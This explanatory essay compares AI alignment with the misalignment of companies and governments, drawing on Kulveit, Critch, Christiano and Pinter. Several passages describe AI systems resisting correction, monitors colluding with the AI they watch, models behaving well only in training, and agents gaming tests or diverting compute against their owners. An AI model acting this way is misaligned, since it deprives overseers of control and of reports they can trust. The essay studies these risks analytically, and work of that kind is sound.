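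Human **whistleblowers** at AI companies need the same protection as whistleblowers anywhere else. Developers can also have one AI monitor another and report on it. An AI monitor has no job or income to lose by reporting, and it can read everything. But a monitor built from the same model may miss the same problems or cooperate with the AI it is watching. It may also raise too many false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor wrongly reports 1% of the harmless ones, about 99 of every 100 reports will be mistaken, even if it catches every harmful action. The people who read the reports may soon stop taking them seriously.

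Rewriting a company's charter changes its official purpose, but its staff may carry on as before. An AI developer can change the model itself through training. The usual method, **gradient descent**, repeatedly calculates how a small change in each of the model's numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce those errors. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how developers can build written principles into a model by having it criticize and rewrite its own answers. Every copy of the new model then has the change, so the developer has no existing staff to persuade. A new instruction without training is much weaker, as the written ban in the simulated market suggests. Even training can mislead developers if a model learns to behave well only while it is being trained.

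An AI model is easier to shut down than a company in some ways. A developer can switch a model off without the job losses that followed Arthur Andersen's collapse, and can often return to an older version. But if the developer has published the model's files, anyone may have a copy, and there is no way to recall every copy.

A more capable AI might also resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI may accept correction more readily if it is uncertain about what people want. Suppose a household robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner $10 and a 40% chance of costing her $10. By that estimate, going ahead would gain her $2 on average. Letting her stop the plan would gain her $6 on average if she knows whether it is a good one. So a robot acting in her interest should not disable its off switch. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain that it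 is right, or if its owner often makes mistakes.

### People inside and numbers inside

Some restraints on institutions have no close counterpart in AI. Companies and agencies are made up of people who mostly share the public's values, and a clerk who wouldn't report a small fraud may still refuse to help poison a town. Institutions also need the cooperation of outsiders, such as banks, suppliers and courts, who can withdraw it. These restraints fail when managers divide the work into pieces that look harmless, or when outsiders know too little, but a company's leaders who wanted to do something monstrous would still need many people to go along.

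AI has compensating advantages for anyone trying to control it. Developers can try running a model under different conditions to see what causes its bad behavior, whereas nobody can rerun Wells Fargo without its sales targets to see how much fraud they caused. Developers can also try to find where a model represents its goals, but nobody can open up a benefits office and locate its goal of saving money. They can try to train a model to be more honest, while no procedure makes thousands of employees a little more honest at once. So far, though, developers are much better at copying and changing models than at understanding how they work inside.

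A fair comparison of how easy AIs and institutions are to control would assume that both have the same powers, because today's institutions have far more power than today's chatbots. The US Federal Reserve pursues high employment and stable prices, makes mistakes, and generally stays within the law. Many people who worry about AI would be delighted with a machine that had the same powers and behaved as well. But nobody can repeatedly test the Federal Reserve in a simulated economy before letting it set interest rates, as they might with an AI.

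### Three conclusions people draw

#### Misaligned companies prove that AI will be misaligned

Companies show that a capable system can harm the public even when most of the people in it are decent. To predict from this how AI will behave by default, we also have to assume that the causes of the harm carry over. Gaps in instructions carry over, and so does competition, since companies build and use AI. A manager's hope of promotion and fear of his boss don't obviously carry over. We also can't infer how companies behave by default from a list of corporate scandals, because it leaves out the companies that behaved well.

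A better version of the argument is that companies sometimes do terrible things even though they consist of people with human values, so an AI without those values should be worse. The premise that an AI would lack human values was easier to believe when people imagined programming one from scratch. Language models learn from human writing, and the single agent in Shen and colleagues' loan task refused to help target vulnerable borrowers. That doesn't make the models safe, but it means the premise needs direct evidence about AI, which an analogy with DuPont can't provide.

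#### Surviving companies shows that AI is manageable

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace takes a common argument for AI catastrophe and replaces "AI" with "corporation". The new argument is roughly that corporations pursue goals that differ from humanity's, and they are more capable than individuals, so they will probably take control of the future or destroy it. Most people don't expect this, so Grace thinks the original argument must be missing something.

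Grace considers the reply that corporations contain people who can rein them in, and that they aren't clever or coherent enough to destroy the world. She answers that the argument for AI risk should then state these limits and show that AI lacks them. This is a fair demand, but it doesn't imply that AI is safe, and Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

The reassuring conclusion depends on the premise that whatever restrains companies will also restrain AI. This is partly true of the AI systems of 2026, which rely on computers, money and permissions that people control. It would not be true of a machine that could do without people's cooperation.

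The record is also less comforting if it includes governments. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, points out that governments are the most powerful organizations, and that they have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them. Surviving this so far is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, the world would still have had about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war.

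In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that fears of a gradual loss of control to AI don't fit what economists have learned about agents who fail their principals. Stuart Armstrong replied, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, that this argument relies on institutions or rivals to stop AI agents from abusing their power. Human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) also applies the economic research on principals and agents to people who delegate to AI, and to AI systems that delegate to each other.

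*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* supports neither side completely. Most of the economists' models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. A search turned up only two papers in which the principal reasoned less well than the agent. The models therefore can't rule out a disaster in which a cleverer agent does something its principal never thought of. The essay also supports Hanson by arguing that people would stop using AI agents if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. Stopping would help only if people noticed the problem in time and could still do without the agents.

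#### Companies are the real danger

Companies have a much longer record of harm than AI, but this doesn't show that AI isn't a serious danger, because past harm is a poor guide to the harm a new technology will do. In 1940, for example, nuclear weapons had killed nobody. Judging by the record alone would also mean ranking governments as more dangerous than companies, because of their wars.

Companies build the most capable AI systems, so many of the same laws would help with the dangers from both companies and AI. Worrying about AI therefore doesn't mean excusing companies, though the idea that it does is part of the slogan's appeal. If a government paid whistleblowers a share of the penalty for concealed risks, as Shapira and Zingales recommend, an engineer at an AI company could claim the money as easily as a chemist at a chemical company.

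## What changes when AI replaces the people inside institutions?

A company's leaders need many people's cooperation to do something monstrous, and some of those people may refuse. Institutions also depend on people's health and prosperity. A factory needs workers who are well enough to work, and a government needs taxpayers with income or property to tax. If AI did all of this work, institutions would have fewer reasons to treat people well.

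### Two ties between institutions and people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over its future in this way even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper uses "alignment" to mean how well a system gives people what they want, which is close to what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned today, and two things keep them that way.

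Deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and institutions' own need for people both help keep institutions aligned with the public interest. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Suppose an extra year of school costs a government $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $40,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the government gets back $12,000, so even a ruler who cares nothing for children gains by educating them. If competition from AI cuts the rise in earnings to $20,000, the government gets back only $6,000, which is less than it spent. Parents may still vote for schools, but the ruler no longer has a financial reason to provide them.

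The same logic applies to companies. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies mostly sell to people who earn wages. If AI did the work, the money now paid to workers would go to the AI's owners, and companies would make products for those owners or for the AI systems themselves.

Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families of its police takes a risk. Automation can remove this check. Robodebt is a small example, since nobody had to persuade thousands of officers to bill people for debts they might not owe. But the remaining officials had many chances to stop the scheme and didn't, so keeping people in an institution doesn't guarantee that it will behave well.

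People might let AI replace them inside institutions because each step benefits the person or company taking it. A company that keeps human managers may fall behind a rival whose AI managers work faster. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few such costs for AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer people able to do them.

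Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and shared out the money, the problem would move from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them, and the AI companies could use their wealth to lobby it. Owning shares might not protect people for long either. The paper cites the blogger Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

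In the paper's mild outcome, people grow richer while the share of the economy they direct shrinks towards zero. In its severe outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, which makes the mild outcome easier to recognize. The paper also distinguishes levels of control. A board that lets software choose its suppliers has lost control of purchasing, but it may still decide what the company is for. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on such low-level losses adding up to a high-level one.

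### What oil states show

The main historical evidence comes from **rentier states**, which live on outside income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. Citing a 1987 book on these states by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, Kulveit and colleagues write that people there who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep elites and the army loyal.

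The political scientist Michael Ross tested this idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences such as income. He found tentative support for three explanations. Low taxes and generous spending may weaken demands for democracy, oil money may pay for repression, and oil wealth may bring fewer of the social changes that usually favour democracy, such as better education and more specialized jobs.

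Countries with oil may also differ from others in ways that Ross didn't measure. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that a growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder transitions to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and kept far more of the profits.

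If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who receives the money. In most oil states, revenue from oil goes straight to the government, while the profits from AI go to companies. A government would resemble an oil state only if it owned those companies or could tax them heavily. Otherwise, it would be short of money and dependent on the companies.

The research is also mostly about dictatorships that last, with less on democracies that collapse. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Oil states also don't generally leave their citizens destitute. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free schooling and health care, though many of the workers there are foreigners without the same rights. Oil states are therefore much better evidence for the mild outcome, in which people lose political influence, than for the severe one.

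Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This shows that voting can keep a government serving a group after it stops depending on that group's work. It doesn't show that voting would protect people if everyone stopped working, because pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves.

### A web of companies that no longer needs customers

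AI researcher Andrew Critch had already described a similar danger in a story. In Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, software companies start selling an assistant that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It soon does most of the managers' work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

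The most automated companies in mining, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, because they can agree deals faster than people can. Together they form a **production web** that can run without outside inputs. Their human staff leave with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to show harm under American competition law. Regulators also can't follow what the companies are doing, because the companies have stopped using ordinary banks.

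Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them to live. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones until they relax theirs. He calls this kind of development a **robust agent-agnostic process**, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps.

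His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, she hurries to catch up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person to. In the production web, competition puts similar pressure on companies to keep up. A company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't, much as a trawler company that holds back leaves more fish for a rival to catch.

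Critch advises against treating such a process as an agent. He accepts that giving each AI system better goals would help, but thinks someone must also reduce the competitive pressure.

### Would a loyal AI ruin its owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the story depends on misaligned AI. Competition can explain why companies automate, produce a great deal and reinvest most of what they earn, but not what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI truly served its shareholders would also automate, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently, but it would use its wealth for the shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive.

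If oxygen began to run out, such an AI would work as hard to secure it as other machines in the story work to secure electricity. It could also warn the board and ask what to do. The companies in the story know of actions that would be much better for their owners but don't take them. Christiano considers this a plain case of misalignment, so he thinks the remedy is to make AI systems that serve the people who delegate to them.

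Christiano also doubted that ruthless companies would have much of an advantage. He estimated that if one group reinvested 95% of its income and spent the rest on a good life, while everyone else reinvested 99%, the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is only about 31%. People could live very well on a small part of such an economy, and taxes already move far more than this from those who save to those who don't.

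The researcher Carl Shulman also argued that governments could agree to slow AI development if their AI advisers were honest. Those advisers would warn leaders that unregulated companies were about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. The United States, its allies and China regulate companies and even invade small countries for much less serious reasons, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. They also account for a large part of the world's economy and an even larger part of its AI industry, so a deal would need only a few governments, and they could afford to slow down.

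Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though they probably wouldn't. But he believed most of the danger would go away if AI systems tried to help their users and didn't lie to them.

#### Critch's answer

Critch replied that a board can lose control gradually, through steps that each seem sensible. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that all boards kept the meetings, but they can't make a deal to do so, partly because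 competition law restricts such deals.

He treats alignment as a matter of degree, so small losses can add up. If a company kept 99.9% of its alignment at each of 1,000 such steps and never recovered any, it would end up with about 37%. But a board that noticed the drift could reverse it, unless rivals had made reversal too expensive.

Critch also thought a culture devoted to expansion could spread because others copied it. A country that cared about human welfare might imitate its rival's automated companies to keep up, and so fill its economy with companies that had no such concern. In 2021, he personally estimated at least a 10% chance that such a race between two or more cultures would cause human extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a single AI system taking over the world. He said both estimates were lower than three years earlier.

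Christiano answered that an AI that keeps the board happy from one meeting to the next, while drifting further from what the board really wants, is a standard example of the misalignment researchers are trying to prevent. A loyal employee would keep working in her employer's interest between meetings.

#### Where they part

By then Critch had accepted the word "misaligned" for the companies in his story, and Christiano had accepted that alignment comes in degrees. Christiano also said that even well-aligned systems might bargain badly with one another. They still disagreed about how much a company would have to give up to keep its AI aligned with its owners.

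Suppose a company with oversight grows by 10% a year and a rival without it grows by 11%. After 30 years, the company with oversight will be about 76% as large as its rival and can probably carry on. If the rival grows by 20% a year, the company with oversight will be about 7% as large. Christiano thinks the growth gap would be tiny once researchers know how to build loyal AI, because a loyal system needs little checking. Critch thinks the gap would be large enough in the early years to make boards give up oversight, and that the boards would fail to agree on a limit.

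Neither offered a measurement, but Christiano's case seems stronger on what happens to owners. Critch's argument requires boards to keep giving up control while honest AI systems warn them where this leads, and governments to do nothing after receiving the same warnings. This is possible, since people do ignore warnings, but it is less plausible when the danger is their own death than when it is the loss of a distant neighbour's drinking water.

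The reply is much weaker when the people harmed don't own the company. An AI that served DuPont's shareholders in 1984 might well have advised against the incinerator, because the harm fell on other people. Direct alignment would keep companies from ruining their owners, but everyone else would have to rely on the government, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the tie between government and the public to weaken. So their argument could hold even if Christiano is right about the production web.

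### Can market prices restrain a disloyal AI?

If some AI systems are disloyal, competition might restrain them or make them worse. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies this question with a mathematical model. Gabor Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks.

In the model, each company has a fixed amount of computing power, A, and an AI agent that decides how to use it. The agent diverts an amount b to something its owner doesn't want, such as passing tests of its software without writing software that works. It uses the rest for the company's business. The owner knows what the agent is like but can't control how it divides the computing power. The agent chooses b to maximize

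m × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is the company's profit and m is the share of profit the agent expects the company to keep. The second term is the agent's reward from diversion. A larger ψ means the agent cares more about this reward, and b₀ governs how quickly the reward from extra diversion shrinks.

Scarcity and falling wages both discourage agents from diverting computing power. If every agent diverts more, companies have less useful computing power and want fewer workers. Wages fall until everyone has a job again, and cheap labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable. In Pinter's main numerical example, halving the useful computing power raises the profit from adding a little more by about 74%. Most of this comes from scarcity, since the rise would be about 59% if wages stayed the same. The agent cares about profit as well as its test scores, so it has more reason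 to return to useful work, though part of that incentive comes from workers earning less.

#### Why shared risk weakens the restraint

Pinter then assumes that diversion can cause a disaster that hits every company, as when an agent's unauthorized actions damage systems that others rely on. If X is the total amount of computing power that agents divert, the chance of this common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

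where ξ measures how quickly the danger grows. The loss destroys part of the companies' income but leaves the agents' test scores untouched. When an agent expects others to divert a lot, it expects its company to keep less of its profit, so useful work seems less worth doing. It diverts more too, which makes the disaster more likely.

Expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling. In the main example, where a common loss destroys 99% of output, the model has three **equilibria**, or levels of diversion at which agents do what they expect one another to do. Pinter reports the levels of diversion, and the other figures follow from his equations.

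| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Output before any loss (100 if nobody diverts) | 99 | 92 | 66 |

The agents and companies are identical in all three columns. The middle equilibrium is fragile because a small change in what agents expect would move them towards one of the others.

Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium if

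ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1

where ρ is the share of output that survives a common loss, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful computing rises by 1%. Several equilibria are therefore possible only if diversion is dangerous enough and the loss severe enough. The left side is about 1.7 in the example. A value above 1 doesn't guarantee several equilibria, but a value below 1 rules them out.

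#### Investment and oversight

In the single-industry version of the model, companies buy too much AI whenever agents divert some of it and the risk isn't too strongly self-reinforcing. Each buyer ignores that adding computing power raises wages for everyone, which encourages diversion, and that it increases the shared risk. In one example, the best amount of AI for society is about 14% less than companies buy. With two industries, the result can reverse, because more AI in a company that makes devices can make software relatively scarce, which draws software agents back to useful work.

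Another result bears on Critch's boards. Suppose owners can pay for hidden tests that make cheating harder. If all owners test more, useful production grows, wages rise and agents have somewhat more reason to cheat, which partly undoes the benefit. But moving a little spending from computing power to testing makes people better off in the model, because it reduces the shared risk without reducing useful output. A company would gain little from making this shift alone, so companies would have to make it together.

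Pinter's model also shows how automation could hurt workers even as AI agents serve their owners better. When AI takes over more tasks and the share needing human labour falls from 65% to 55%, output rises by about 5%, wages fall by about 11%, and diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of computing power. This outcome is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear than to the production web. If companies responded by buying more AI, diversion might not fall.

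#### Numbers from AI models

To find plausible values, Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, about an imagined population of 10,000 software companies. The questions covered how much computing power agents would divert without any shared risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after such a loss. With the models' central answers, every case has a single equilibrium, in which agents divert 1% to 6.6% of computing power and the yearly chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%.

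This is weak evidence that the danger is small. The low diversion was already in the models' answers, and the equations raise it by no more than 0.13 percentage points. AI models also learn from much the same writing, so twelve similar answers from four of them are far from independent. Pinter could not verify which model versions had answered, and he chose some important values himself, including b₀ and γ.

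Two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied are more pessimistic, implying a chance of common loss of about 68% and 83%. Pinter also got three equilibria by combining values from within one model's stated ranges, though no model had proposed that combination. He presents the exercise as exploratory and suggests measuring how much computing power real agents divert. Until someone does, his model can show how prices and shared risk interact but not which matters more.

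Pinter's model also can't test the whole disempowerment argument. It assumes that people own every company and receive all the wages and profits, so they can become poorer but can't lose ownership. The model also has no government that decides whether people still matter.

### How far replacement has gone

People still do most of the paid work in the economy as a whole. Labour's share of American income has stayed at roughly 60% for more than a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite, though these end before the advances of 2025 and 2026. The share would also lag behind any loss of human control, because a manager who approves whatever her software recommends still draws a salary, which counts as labour income.

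AI companies have gone further. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, which suggests rapid change, but the figure is self-reported. OpenAI's agents still often need human help with longer tasks. These companies build the technology and have strong reasons to use it early, so they are a poor guide to what a hospital or a tax office does.

The argument depends on who can stop the work, but such figures only measure who does it. Kulveit and colleagues propose better measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the amount they spend without supervision and the role they play in lawmaking and policing. A company could also record how often its managers overrule the software and estimate how long a department would take to get running without it.

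### What would count for each side

Christiano and Critch both expect companies to automate, so a falling labour share would not show which of them is right. They disagree about oversight, and competition between companies will provide evidence on that. If companies that keep human approval for important decisions grow about as fast as those that don't, there is little support for the race Critch describes. His account becomes much more plausible if careful companies keep losing business and their boards say openly that they dropped checks to keep up.

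Evidence of what AI systems do when nobody is checking would also help. Christiano's view would gain support if they told their owners, without being asked, about slow harms the owners would rather not hear about, and handed back control promptly when told to. It would lose support if systems that passed every test of loyalty still led their companies to outcomes the owners hated. The AI companies' pauses in 2026 count slightly in his favour, because managers saw a danger and stopped some of the work, but a pause of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than permanently slower growth.

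The best test of the wider argument about disempowerment would be a country that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies. If its government then cut schooling, ignored strikes and made voting harder, that would match the pattern Ross found in oil states. If people without jobs kept their benefits and could still vote a government out, as pensioners can, the deliberate tie would be stronger than Kulveit and colleagues expect. Researchers would need to watch the country for a long time, because a government can stay generous for years after it no longer needs to be.
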